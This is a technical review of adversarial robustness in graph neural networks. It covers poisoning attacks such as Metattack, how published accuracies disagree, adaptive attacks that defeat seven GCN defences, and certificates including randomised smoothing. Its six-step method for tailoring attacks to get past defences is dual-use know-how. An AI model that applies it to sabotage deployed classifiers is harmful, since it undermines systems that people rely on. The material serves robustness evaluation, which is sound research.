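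A poisoning attack can alter the weights the model uses for every prediction by changing the graph near labelled papers. Li and colleagues describe the result as a distribution shift, because the neighbourhoods of the labelled papers no longer resemble those of the papers the model has to classify.

In one experiment, Metattack's false links were made one-way. The attack became stronger than the original when the links carried word features only into the labelled papers, and much weaker when they carried them only into the test papers.

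If the concentration matters this much, the number of labels should change the strength of the attack, and it does. Li and colleagues changed 10% of Cora's links under different splits:

| Labelled for training | Clean accuracy, % | After Metattack, % | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.6 | 71.6 | 11.9 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 80.4 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 87.2 | 83.1 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 93.7 | 79.4 | 14.3 |

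Doubling the share of labelled papers from 10% to 20% cut the damage by more than half. When 90% of papers are labelled, the test papers are the smaller group, and Metattack concentrates on them rather than the labelled ones. PGD with cross-entropy concentrated its changes near the labelled papers at every split and had no measurable effect once 80% of papers had labels. A defence tested with 20% of papers labelled will therefore look much better than one tested with 10%, even if the two are equally good.

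In an evasion attack, changes around labelled papers are mostly wasted, and Li and colleagues advise attackers to leave those papers alone.

### Comparison with random changes

Random changes do far less harm than Meta-Self's changes with the same budget. When each attack changed 10% of Cora-ML's links, DICE's random changes raised the GCN's error by 2.9 points, while Meta-Self raised it by 17.9. On CiteSeer, the increases were 1.2 and 10.1 points.

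DICE, however, isn't pure noise, because it uses the true topics of all papers, including the test papers. This gives it more information than Metattack. But it uses about half its budget to remove edges, whereas nearly all truly random flips would add them. It isn't clear whether DICE or random flips would do more damage.

The location of the changed links explains part of the gap. When Li and colleagues restricted DICE and random changes to the neighbourhoods of labelled papers, both became more damaging on Cora and CiteSeer. A more informative baseline would add and remove as many links as the attack does, with the same number of changes touching labelled papers. Any damage the attack does beyond that baseline would then come from its choice of particular links.

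### Why published accuracies disagree

The table collects GCN accuracy under these attacks, in per cent. Blank cells are budgets without a comparable figure.

| Study and attack | Graph | Weights | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and Günnemann, Meta-Self | Cora-ML | retrained | 83.4 | 75.5 | 65.5 | |
| Li and colleagues, Metattack | Cora | retrained | 83.6 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 60.3 |
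| Zhu and colleagues, Meta-Self | Cora | retrained | 83.1 | | | 32.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, PGD | Cora | fixed | 81.9 | 72.1 | 67.3 | 59.8 |
| Geisler and colleagues, PR-BCD | Cora-ML | fixed | 82.7 | | 64.5 | |
| Zügner and Günnemann, Meta-Self | CiteSeer | retrained | 71.5 | 65.4 | 61.4 | |
| Li and colleagues, Metattack | CiteSeer | retrained | 74.6 | 71.1 | 67.5 | 56.3 |

Some of the differences come from how the experiments were set up. Xu and colleagues use 140 labels on the whole of Cora, Geisler and colleagues use 20 labels per topic on Cora-ML, and the other three label 10% of the nodes in the largest component. Both fixed-weight results also come from transductive evasion tests.

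The 28-point gap between the two Cora results at a 20% budget is harder to explain. Li and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues use the same 2,485 papers, 5,069 links, split sizes and nominal budget, and their accuracies before the attack differ by only half a point. One study may have counted each link twice and so allowed double the changes, or the two may have used different versions of Metattack or trained the surrogate differently. The 10-step result on Cora-ML shows that one training setting can change accuracy by five points at a 5% budget.

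Whatever the cause, a defence that reaches 60% accuracy under a 20% Metattack is 28 points better than the GCN by one of these measurements and no better by the other. A published improvement therefore means little unless the undefended GCN was attacked with the same code in the same experiment. Because none of these attacks finds the worst possible graph within a given budget, the fairest figure for that budget is the lowest accuracy under any of them, with at least one tanh-loss attack included.

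## Testing a model that claims to be robust

Researchers have proposed dozens of defended versions of the GCN, and their papers generally report higher accuracy under attack than an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues collected 49 such defences from major conferences and journals, and found that almost nobody had tested them with an attack designed to get past the defence. They designed such attacks for seven popular defences, and most turned out to be little or no more robust than an undefended GCN.

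### How the defences work

Most defences try to weaken false links. The simplest is Jaccard-GCN, which Wu and colleagues based on their finding that false links tend to join papers with few words in common. Before training, it deletes every link whose Jaccard index (the number of words the two papers share divided by the number that appear in either) is at or below a threshold. At a threshold of zero, it deletes only links between papers that share no words. Higher thresholds also delete real citations. *TopFeaRe*, by Fan, Chen and colleagues, tests thresholds from 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.1, two average Cora papers, with 19 vocabulary words each, would need to share at least four words to keep their link.

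SVD-GCN also cleans the graph before training, but it doesn't use the papers' words. It uses singular value decomposition to write the adjacency matrix as a sum of patterns, each with a strength, and keeps only the strongest (50, for example). Papers with many links produce the strongest patterns. In a detached group where one hub has k links and the other papers link only to the hub, the patterns have strength √k. A hub with 100 links produces patterns of strength 10, compared with 1 for an isolated link. A false link between two papers with few links mostly disappears from this low-rank approximation, as do many real links.

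The table shows percentage accuracy on clean graphs, as reported by Fan and colleagues and by Ai, Zhu and colleagues in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*.

| Model | Cora-ML (Fan) | Cora (Fan) | CiteSeer (Fan) | Cora (Ai) | CiteSeer (Ai) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.1 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 82.9 | 71.7 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 84.2 | 82.2 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 71.4 |
| SVD-GCN | 82.7 | 78.0 | 68.3 | | |
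| GNNGuard | | | | 81.8 | 72.0 |

Jaccard-GCN lowers clean accuracy by less than one point on any of these graphs, which is within the usual variation between runs. SVD-GCN lowers it by two to five points, so it is worth using only if it prevents at least that much loss under attack.

Pro-GNN learns a cleaner graph during training. It starts from the graph it receives and alternates between updating the GCN's weights and updating a weight Sᵢⱼ for each link. The link weights have to keep the classification loss low and stay close to the original graph. They also have to keep this sum small:

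½ Σ Sᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is paper i's row of words and dᵢ is the total weight of its links. A strong link between papers with very different words adds a lot to the sum, so training weakens it. After each update, Pro-GNN also subtracts a small constant from every singular value and every link weight and sets any that would become negative to zero, so weak patterns and weak links disappear first.

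GNNGuard reweights links inside the GCN, before each layer. It computes the cosine similarity between the current features of two linked papers, drops the link if the similarity is below 0.1, and otherwise gives more weight to more similar neighbours. In the first layer, the features are the papers' words. For two papers with 19 words each, the similarity is the number of shared words divided by 19, so GNNGuard drops a link with one shared word (0.05) and keeps a link with two (0.11). An attacker needs only a few suitable papers to get past this filter. Even if every word were equally common, about 65 papers in Cora's largest component would share two or more words with a given paper by chance.

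Soft-Median-GDC, by Geisler and colleagues, changes the averaging step by giving less weight to neighbours whose features are far from the neighbourhood's median. Suppose five neighbours have the values 0.8, 1, 1, 1.2 and 6 for one feature, and the 6 comes from a false link. The ordinary average is 2, but the median is 1, and the soft median stays close to it because a neighbour's weight falls exponentially with distance. The protection fails once false neighbours outnumber real ones, since the median then moves to the false neighbours and the real ones become the outliers. Before averaging, the model uses personalised PageRank to connect each paper with up to 64 others, which probably makes such a majority harder to create.

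Several times in each training round, GRAND blanks all the words of randomly chosen papers, spreads the remaining words along the unchanged links, and feeds the result to an MLP. It penalises the model when the predictions from these passes disagree. The model therefore can't rely too heavily on any one neighbour.

The seventh defence, RGCN, gives every paper a mean and a variance for each feature, and multiplies the feature by e^(−γ × variance). With γ = 1, a feature with variance 0.1 keeps 90% of its value, while one with variance 2 keeps 14%.

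### Tests that take the defence into account

In the usual test of a defence, the researcher finds changes that fool a plain GCN and applies them to the defended model. Jaccard-GCN is very likely to pass, because it deletes the kind of link that attacks on a plain GCN add. An adaptive attack assumes full knowledge of the defence, so an attacker targeting Jaccard-GCN would add only links that its filter keeps.

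Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted the 49 defences by approach and chose which ones to attack before running any experiments. They usually picked the most cited defence in each group.

| Approach | Defences found | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the graph before training | 7 | Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN |
| Learn a cleaner graph | 4 | Pro-GNN |
| Train on attacked graphs, or for provable robustness | 10 | none |
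| Other changes to training | 10 | GRAND |
| Reweight links by a rule | 5 | GNNGuard |
| Reweight links with a probabilistic model | 6 | RGCN |
| Robust averaging | 4 | Soft-Median-GDC |
| Other architectures | 3 | none |

The study used the largest component of CiteSeer and a graph it calls "Cora ML", although the graph's size shows that it is the largest component of Cora. The papers were divided 10/10/80, and every experiment was repeated on five splits. The main budgets for whole-graph attacks were 5% of links for evasion and 2.5% for poisoning, or about 253 and 126 links in the Cora graph. The targeted attacks had 120 targets per split, 20 from each of six groups. The groups ranged from papers with one link to papers with 15 to 25 links. The main comparison for targeted attacks allows as many link changes as the target has links.

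Mujkanovic and colleagues made their comparison stricter than usual in two ways. They tuned the plain GCN as well as the defences, and found that many defences were less robust with their original settings. They also recorded the strongest attack result at each budget from all the attacks they tried, including those they had designed for other defences.

A whole-graph test can be summarised by the area between the model's accuracy curve and the accuracy of an MLP, up to the budget where the two meet. If two models start with the same accuracy and decline in straight lines, the one that reaches the MLP's accuracy after half as many changes to the graph gets half the score.

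### Building an adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues give a six-step procedure. Their attack on SVD-GCN shows what each step involves.

1. Work out how the defence operates. SVD-GCN replaces the graph with its strongest patterns, so a false link is useful to the attacker only if it survives this replacement.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses. One option is to reuse changes that fooled a similar model. Another is to try every possible single change around the target, keep the most harmful one and repeat. Ordinary Nettack works badly against SVD-GCN because it spends its budget on links that the approximation removes.
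3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model, starting with a cheap one. For SVD-GCN they began with the fast gradient attack (FGA), which computes the gradient once and flips the highest-ranked pairs. Stronger options are PGD for evasion and, for poisoning, attacks that differentiate through training. Their own Meta-PGD combines PGD's fractional flips with Metattack's gradient through training, so it can reverse early choices.
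4. Repair the gradient if the defence makes it useless. The gradient through a singular value decomposition is very unstable, so they replaced that operation with a simpler approximation during the search.
5. Choose a loss that rises when the attack gets better. For whole-graph attacks they mostly used the tanh loss or a margin computed from probabilities.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as its step size and number of steps. Metattack, for example, could become weaker when the model inside it trained with the popular Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent.

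The final test has to use the complete defence, with everything that the attacker simplified during the search put back.

The approximation in step 4 estimates how much of each changed link SVD-GCN will keep. Let v₁, …, v₅₀ be the singular vectors of the 50 strongest patterns. Each paper j gets the score

pⱼ = v₁(j)² + … + v₅₀(j)²

which lies between 0 and 1. A change to the link between i and j then counts with the weight (pᵢ + pⱼ)/2. During the search, the attacker keeps the clean graph's low-rank approximation fixed and adds the weighted changes to it, so there is no need to differentiate through the decomposition.

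The scores of all papers add up to 50, so the average score among Cora's 2,485 papers is 0.02. A false link between two average papers has a weight of 0.02 and almost disappears. If a hub has a score of 0.9, a link between it and an average paper has a weight of 0.46. The attacker should therefore connect papers to hubs, and the strongest attacks on SVD-GCN did join papers with very many links. (Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the adjacency matrix as positive semi-definite, which is impossible for a non-zero matrix with zeros on its diagonal. Anyone who uses eigenvectors here should rank them by the absolute size of their eigenvalues.)

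The paper that introduced SVD-GCN already included an adaptive attack. It replaced the strongest patterns in Nettack's changes with those of the clean graph, which produced a dense matrix of fractional links. This attack did less damage than the new one, even though it broke the rule that a link is either present or absent. A model that withstands one adaptive attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a better one.

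Other defences required different adjustments to the attack. GNNGuard's cut-off at 0.1 suppresses the gradient for dissimilar pairs, so the attackers moved the cut-off to a point in the calculation where it didn't. Against Pro-GNN, PGD found changes that worked only when the victim trained from the same random starting weights. The attackers fixed this by training several copies from different starting weights and attacking a randomly chosen copy at each step. They also dropped the low-rank term from the search and started Meta-PGD from changes that had already fooled a GCN.

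A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. Those times are short enough that the inventor of a new defence can reasonably try to attack it themselves.

### How the seven defences did

SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora fell to 24% under whole-graph poisoning and to 9% under evasion. Both figures are lower than the accuracy of assigning every paper to the "neural networks" class.

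Almost half of the defences did worse than the plain GCN under whole-graph attacks, and most of the others did about as well as it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than originally reported. GRAND did well on CiteSeer but less well on Cora, so a defence that works on one of these graphs won't necessarily work on the other.

Adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores by 40% on average compared with the usual tests. The 40% is a relative fall in the area under a curve, not a 40-point drop in accuracy. The fall was statistically significant in 85% of the comparisons.

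The links that attackers chose help explain why the defences failed. Successful false links against Jaccard-GCN joined papers that shared at least one word, as the filter requires, but the papers were on different topics about as often as those linked in attacks on a plain GCN. Sharing a word is a poor test of whether two papers share a topic. GNNGuard restricted attackers more, forcing them to link papers with very similar features and delete more real links.

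An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a better attack may exist. The defences probably look more robust relative to the GCN than they are, because several research groups have spent years improving attacks on the GCN, while most of the adaptive attacks here were first attempts. The targeted poisoning results probably also overstate robustness, for both the GCN and the defences, because Mujkanovic and colleagues designed the changes to the graph against models with fixed weights and then retrained the models on the changed graph.

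Only one defence was tested on a large graph, ogbn-arxiv. Because this graph has numerical features instead of words, the test used a version of Jaccard-GCN that filters edges by cosine similarity. In a single run, it did somewhat better than the GCN under a standard attack but slightly worse under an adaptive one.

"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" comes with the changed graphs from all its attacks, which can serve as a quick first check of a new defence. If the defence loses its advantage on any of these graphs, it isn't robust, and no new attack is needed to show that. Changes designed for Pro-GNN were especially good at fooling other models. Passing the check is much weaker evidence, because the collection has no attacks designed for the new defence. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and whole-graph setting, the attack designed for a model damaged it more than an attack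 designed for any other model. SVD-GCN, for example, would partly pass the check if the graphs made for it were left out.

### Why GNNGuard does well in another benchmark

GNNGuard looks much better in the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after a single link is changed. The averages cover six published attacks and the naive rule, which picks links using papers' degrees and features but not gradients.

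| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | CiteSeer, GCN | CiteSeer, GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule, evasion | 13.2 | 6.3 | 15.2 | 4.7 |
| Nettack, evasion | 29.6 | 6.8 | 28.1 | 4.7 |
| PR-BCD, evasion | 32.1 | 8.1 | 34.5 | 3.1 |
| Average, evasion | 26.7 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 3.9 |
| Average, poisoning | 29.4 | 8.2 | 29.9 | 4.5 |

GNNGuard prevents most of the errors, but the first two rows show that these attacks are a weak test of it. Against a GCN, Nettack causes about twice as many errors as the naive rule. Its links are chosen to fool a plain GCN, and against GNNGuard they cause hardly any more errors than the naive rule in Cora and no more in CiteSeer. Links chosen to get past GNNGuard's similarity filter might cause many more.

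Ngo and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks tailored to a defence's mechanism, because they study what happens when neither side has access to the other's model or strategy. They did run PR-BCD directly against defended models, and report only marginal differences from the version that uses a surrogate. But running a gradient attack on a defended model is only the third of the six steps. If the defence suppresses the gradients of useful links, the attack can miss them unless someone repairs the gradient first.

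The two studies are therefore compatible. Ngo and colleagues show that GNNGuard can greatly reduce errors when an attacker makes one change and doesn't tailor it to the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested attackers who know the defence and can make more changes, and found that most defences then offer little or no benefit. The first result may matter in practice, since a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about a model. But relying on an attacker's ignorance for long would be risky, because GNNGuard's code is public.

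### Adversarial training and remembered graphs

Adversarial training is a common defence that Mujkanovic and colleagues chose not to attack. In each round, the defender attacks the current model and then updates its weights to do better on the attacked graph. As a formula, the defender looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over A′ of L(θ, A′) ]

where A′ can be any graph within the budget around the original graph A, and L is the classification loss.

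Adversarial training has a problem under poisoning because the defender has only a graph that the attacker has already changed. The model learns to give stable predictions on graphs close to the poisoned one, which may reinforce the attack. Testing also takes a lot of computation. If each of 100 training rounds contains 20 attack steps, an attacker who differentiates through the whole process must go through 2,000 attack steps as well as the training itself. Mujkanovic and colleagues give both reasons for leaving adversarial training out, and add that earlier gains came from additional tricks such as self-training.

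Self-training uses the model's own predictions as labels for the unlabelled papers. In an evasion test, this can make a model look robust because it has memorized the clean graph, a problem Gosch and colleagues identified in 2023. Suppose a GCN classifies 82% of test papers correctly on the clean graph, and the defender trains an MLP to reproduce its prediction for every paper. Nearly every paper has its own combination of words, so a large enough MLP could memorize all the predictions. It would also score 82%, and no change to the links could lower that score. But for a paper that wasn't in the graph during training, the MLP would have no memorized prediction and would have to rely on the paper's words alone.

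When a model is trained on attacked graphs with self-training, the loss is lowest if each paper keeps its stored label however its links change, so the model may learn to ignore the links. Withholding the test papers until after training removes the advantage this gives the model in a robustness test. The same precaution applies to any defence that saves information about the graph. For example, if Pro-GNN learns its link weights on the clean graph, anyone running an evasion test has to specify whether the model predicts from those saved weights or from the attacked links.

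### Two defences from 2026

TopFeaRe, the defence by Fan and colleagues, deletes links before training. It scores the similarity of each pair of papers as 0.3 times the overlap between their two-hop neighbourhoods plus 0.7 times the cosine similarity of their words, and removes links between the least similar papers first. After each removal it checks a measure of connection strength, derived from a model of the graph as a dynamical system, and restores the link if the measure has fallen.

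After Metattack changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML, a GCN with TopFeaRe classified 79.2% of test papers correctly, compared with 62.8% for SVD-GCN, 59.2% for Jaccard-GCN and 56.7% for a plain GCN. The other tests used DICE, PGD with cross-entropy and Nettack. None of the four attacks accounts for TopFeaRe's removal rule. An adaptive attacker could start by adding links only between papers that have high similarity scores but different topics.

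Some of these tests would be easy for almost any model. Fan and colleagues ran Nettack on CiteSeer papers with more than ten links and allowed at most five changes. The undefended GCN's accuracy fell only from 83.4% to 83.0% after five changes, so the test can't show whether a defence helps. The PGD attack was also weak, since Jaccard-GCN still classified 81.2% of Cora-ML papers correctly with a quarter of the links changed.

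TopFeaRe's results may also benefit from information about the size of the attack. The setting α determines how many links TopFeaRe deletes, and the pseudocode describes α as the rate of adversarial perturbation. Fan and colleagues chose the best of six values in their experiments. If they chose a new value for each attack strength, they tuned the defence using information that a real defender would lack.

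Ai and colleagues change the order of training instead of the graph. They reason that a poisoning attack fits its false links to the papers' original words, so a model that first learns something else should be harder to poison. Progressive structural training starts with a random subset of the links and adds more in stages. Structural fine-tuning first trains the model on words alone, then with the links for only three to five rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 20% of links changed in the attacked columns. GraD is a poisoning attack that distributes its budget differently from Metattack.

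| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, Metattack | Cora, GraD | CiteSeer, clean | CiteSeer, Metattack | CiteSeer, GraD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.9 | 64.2 | 73.2 | 71.7 | 59.6 | 67.8 |
| With progressive training | 82.5 | 81.1 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 69.8 | 71.2 |
| With fine-tuning | 83.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

On Cora, Metattack damages the plain GCN more than GraD does, but it damages the model with progressive training less. The strongest attack on an undefended model can therefore be a poor choice for testing a defended one.

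Ai and colleagues say they consider attackers with complete knowledge of the model, but neither attack in the table was designed for their training methods. Fine-tuning also has a particular advantage against Metattack, which does nearly all its damage by corrupting the weights during training, because a fine-tuned model trains with the false links for only a few rounds. An attack could still succeed by using false links that mislead a model whose weights are sound.

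Their results on ogbn-arxiv fit this explanation. They used PR-BCD there because Metattack needs too much memory on large graphs. With 10% of links changed, the fine-tuned GCN's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 41.5%. The plain GCN did worse, at 29.5%, but the fine-tuned GCN still lost 25.5 points, compared with about one point under Metattack on Cora with the same share of links changed. The graphs also differ, so the attack may not explain the whole difference. Running PR-BCD on Cora would help to settle this, and so would adapting Metattack to fine-tuning. The adapted attack should take little compute, because the attacker would have to differentiate through only the three to five rounds that use the links.

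## Proving that no small change alters a prediction

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes a given prediction. It therefore sets a lower limit on robustness, whereas an attack sets only an upper limit, because a better attack may exist.

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) tests a GCN on Cora-ML against an attacker who may change 12 words. It certifies 54% of papers as robust and finds working attacks on about a quarter, so the true robust share lies between 54% and about 75%. The remaining fifth, which have neither a proof nor a known attack, may include both papers vulnerable to changes nobody has found and safe papers that the proof method is too crude to certify.

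A certificate covers only the kind of change and the budget it was computed for, and most certificates assume that the model's weights stay fixed. A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is right, since a model that labelled every paper "neural networks" would be certified for every paper at any budget.

### Word changes in a GCN

In Zügner and Günnemann's setting, the attacker may change up to Q words in total across the papers within two hops of the target, and up to 1% of the vocabulary in any one paper. The citations stay fixed. Certifying the target requires finding the lowest margin that any allowed change can produce.

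Without the ReLU, the attacker would simply pick the Q words with the largest effect. With the ReLU, the effect of one word depends on which others have changed. Zügner and Günnemann get around this in three steps:

1. For every hidden number in the network, compute the lowest value R and the highest value S that it can take before the ReLU. If a number starts at 1 and the allowed changes can move it by at most 2 either way, R is −1 and S is 3.
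2. If the whole range is positive, the ReLU does nothing, and if it is all negative, the output is zero. If the range includes both signs, allow any output between the true one and the straight line that rises from 0 at R to S at S. In the example, an input of 0 really gives 0, but the relaxed network may output anything up to 0.75.
3. Find the lowest margin over all allowed changes and all these outputs. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly.

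The relaxed network allows every output the real network can produce, as well as others, so its lowest margin is never above the true one. If that margin is positive against every rival topic, the prediction is certified. The linear program also allows fractions of words, but Zügner and Günnemann prove that some optimal solution always uses whole words, so allowing fractions does not lower the margin further.

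Solving a linear program for every paper would be slow. Zügner and Günnemann instead use one standard guess at a solution to each program's dual, a related problem. Any permitted solution to the dual, even a poor one, gives a valid lower limit on the original program's minimum. Compared with careful optimisation, using the guess lowers the average largest certified budget by only 0.54 words on Cora-ML and 0.18 on CiteSeer.

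The calculation also identifies the words whose change should harm the prediction most. Zügner and Günnemann change those words and run the real GCN. If the prediction changes, that proves the paper vulnerable. Across Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PubMed, the method left at most 30% of papers undecided at any budget, meaning it proved them neither robust nor vulnerable.

| | Cora-ML, ordinary training | Cora-ML, robust training | CiteSeer, ordinary training | CiteSeer, robust training |
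|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified for 12 word changes | 54% | 91% | 17% | 76% |
| Average largest certified budget, in words | 16.4 | 35.6 | 6.8 | 18.5 |
| Accuracy on unlabelled papers | 83% | 83% | 67% | 68% |

Robust training adds a penalty whenever the lower limit on a paper's margin falls below a target. Measured on the raw scores, the target is about 2.2 for labelled papers and 0.4 for unlabelled ones. It is smaller for unlabelled papers because training uses the model's own prediction as their topic, and that prediction may be wrong. Robust training with a budget of 12 words did not reduce accuracy, but raising the budget to 48 words lowered test accuracy on CiteSeer from 68% to 66%.

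The 91% includes all stable predictions, whether right or wrong. The model correctly classifies every paper in the labelled tenth of Cora-ML and 83% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is about 85%. The share of papers that are both certified and correctly classified is therefore between 76% and 85%.

Twelve word changes are substantial, since the average Cora-ML paper contains about 51 vocabulary words and the attacker may make all twelve to the target paper. Almost all the papers certified for 50 or more changes had at least 80% of their two-hop neighbourhood in a single predicted class.

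Later work has tried to tighten such bounds. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) uses polyhedra to enclose the values each part of a GCN can take, and its bounds can also be used in robust training. GCORN, a GCN variant in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, constrains its weight matrices so that the model resists changes to node features. Its theory concerns expected robustness, which is weaker than a certificate because a model that does well on average can still fail in the worst case.

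### Link changes in a PageRank model

Link changes are harder to bound in a GCN because they alter Â, which appears in both layers. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, avoid the problem by certifying a different model. It uses personalised PageRank to spread each paper's word-based scores through the graph, so the margin of paper v over a rival topic is

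margin(v) = Σᵤ πᵥ(u) · [score of u for v's topic − score of u for the rival]

Here a random walk keeps jumping back to v, and πᵥ(u) is the share of its time that it spends at u. Changing links affects only πᵥ(u), so the attacker tries to steer the walk towards papers that favour the rival class.

If the budget is a separate limit for each paper, the policy iteration algorithm finds the worst graph exactly. It starts from any set of changes and computes, for each paper, how much a walk passing through it adds to the margin on average. It then picks the link changes at each paper that lower this amount most, within that paper's limit, and repeats both steps until the choices stop changing. Because the answer is exact, the algorithm either certifies each paper or finds a working attack on it. One run per pair of topics covers all papers.

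An overall limit on changes makes the problem NP-hard, since each change at one paper leaves fewer for the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore use a relaxation, which gives only a lower bound on the margin, so some papers are again left undecided. Solving the relaxation can also be slow. When a later study tried to certify 50 Cora-ML papers against added links under an overall limit, the computation took more than 12 hours.

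The method treats links as one-way, so an attacker can change one direction of a citation without the other. It also holds fixed the links of a spanning tree, a minimal set that keeps the graph connected. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the method to limits on the attacker that weight adding a link differently from removing one.

Many more papers could be certified when the attacker could only remove links than when they could also add them. Bojchevski and Günnemann limit the number of link changes at each paper to its number of links minus 11, plus an "attack strength" s, or to zero if the result is negative. At s = 5, the attacker can't change the outgoing links of any paper with six or fewer, which is probably most of Cora-ML. A high certified share at low attack strength therefore reflects these limits on the attacker as much as the model's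 robustness.

Increasing robustness hardly reduces accuracy here either. Making the walk jump back more often increased robustness and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Robust training, tested at s = 10 against an attacker who could only remove links, raised the certified share by around 13%. On CiteSeer, it also raised the F1 score, a measure that balances errors across topics, from 0.70 to as much as 0.73.

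In 2020, Zügner and Günnemann published a certificate that covers link changes for the GCN itself. It also assumes a limit on the number of link changes per paper, and it works only for a small class of models.

### Majority votes over noisy graphs

Randomised smoothing works for any model because it uses only the model's predictions. It makes many randomly changed copies of the data, classifies the paper in each copy, and returns the most common topic. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original model.

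Take a single bit, such as whether a paper contains the word "bayesian", and let the noise flip each bit with probability 0.1. Suppose the attacker changes this bit from 0 to 1. The noisy copies fall into two groups:

| Noisy copies in which the bit is | Share before the attack | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

All other bits get the same noise before and after the attack, so they can be left out of the comparison. Suppose the winning topic gets 95% of the votes before the attack. Nobody knows which copies those votes come from, so the proof must assume the worst case, that they come from copies that become rare after the attack.

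The worst case therefore puts as many votes as possible in the first group. This group holds 0.90 of the 0.95, but after the attack it makes up only 0.10 of all copies. The remaining 0.05 comes from the second group, whose copies become nine times as common (0.9/0.1 = 9), so those votes grow to 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. The topic keeps at least 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55 of the votes, which is a majority, so the prediction is certified.

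At 94%, only 0.04 is left for the second group, so the worst case is 0.10 + 9 × 0.04 = 0.46. This is below one half, so the prediction isn't certified; certification requires more than 94.4%. The attack may still fail, since the real votes are unlikely to be distributed in the worst possible way.

Certifying more changes requires a much larger majority. With two changed bits, the copies fall into three groups according to how many of those bits the noise flips. Repeating the calculation gives a threshold of 99.4% for two changes and 99.93% for three. The vote share is an estimate from a limited sample. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, use a million noisy copies and 99% confidence. With these settings, even a unanimous vote at this noise level would certify at most five changes.

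Stronger noise would allow more changes to be certified, but flipping every bit with the same probability fills sparse data with false entries. At a probability of 0.1, an average Cora-ML paper loses five of its 51 words and gains about 280 false ones. For links, even a probability of 0.01 gives each paper about 28 false neighbours, compared with fewer than six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two probabilities, a large one for deleting words or links and a small one for adding them. Deleting words with probability 0.6 and adding them with probability 0.01 removes about 30 words from the average paper and adds about 28.

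This gives separate guarantees for words an attacker removes and words they add. The next table shows the share of votes the winning topic needs in each case, using the calculation above.

| Words the attacker changes | Equal noise of 0.1 | Unequal noise, words removed | Unequal noise, words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 69.7% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 99.93% | 88.9% | 99.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 99.7% | over 99.999% |

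Removals are easier to certify because the noise already deletes many words, so a topic that wins anyway can't depend heavily on a few of them. Bojchevski and colleagues measured the largest certified number of changes for a GCN, averaged over papers (probably on Cora-ML, though the table doesn't name the graph):

| Chance of adding a word | Chance of deleting a word | Removals certified | Additions certified |
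|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Each figure applies to an attacker who makes only that kind of change. In the last row, no paper can be certified for more than three additions. The noise in that row never adds words, so the known votes all come from copies without the attacker's words. These copies make up 0.8³ = 51% of the total after three additions, but only 41% after four.

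Added links are the hardest change to certify. In a test that certified links and words together, Bojchevski and colleagues randomly deleted each link with probability 0.4 and added each absent one with probability 0.00002. On Cora-ML this removes about 3,200 of the 7,981 links and adds about 80. Certifying a prediction against one removed link then requires 80% of the votes, and against one added link 99.998%. They judged none of the three graph neural networks they tested "really robust", least of all to link changes.

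Certificates for removals may also help against added links. If an attacker has already added a few false citations, the clean graph is the observed one with those links removed. A certificate for that many removals then guarantees the same prediction on both graphs. This holds only if the model's weights are the same in both cases, so it doesn't cover poisoning.

Word noise has little effect on accuracy. Accuracy differed by at most two points across the settings tested on Cora-ML, and some settings were more accurate than the original GCN. Link noise lowered accuracy, and higher noise probabilities lowered it further. Certifying every Cora-ML test paper took less than 25 minutes. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence, so up to about 25 of the some 2,500 test papers could have wrong certificates on average.

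Bojchevski and colleagues found that, on Cora-ML, smoothing did slightly better than Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 certificate for removed words and worse for added ones. Smoothing also certified many more papers against removed links than Bojchevski and Günnemann's 2019 relaxation did. The smoothed classifier is a different and often more robust model than the one the older methods certify, so these comparisons reflect differences in both the certification method and the model.

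### One set of changes for all papers

Counting the papers that have individual certificates underestimates how many predictions would survive an attack on the whole graph. In that count, the attacker can alter the graph differently for each paper, but in a whole-graph attack every prediction comes from the same altered graph.

Suppose the predictions for 100 papers are each certified against up to four word changes, and an attacker can make ten changes in total. No individual certificate covers ten changes. But a change can affect a paper's prediction only if it falls within that paper's receptive field, the part of the graph whose words the model uses to make the prediction. If the 100 receptive fields don't overlap, the attacker needs at least five changes to alter each prediction and can therefore alter at most two. At least 98 of the predictions are guaranteed to stay the same.

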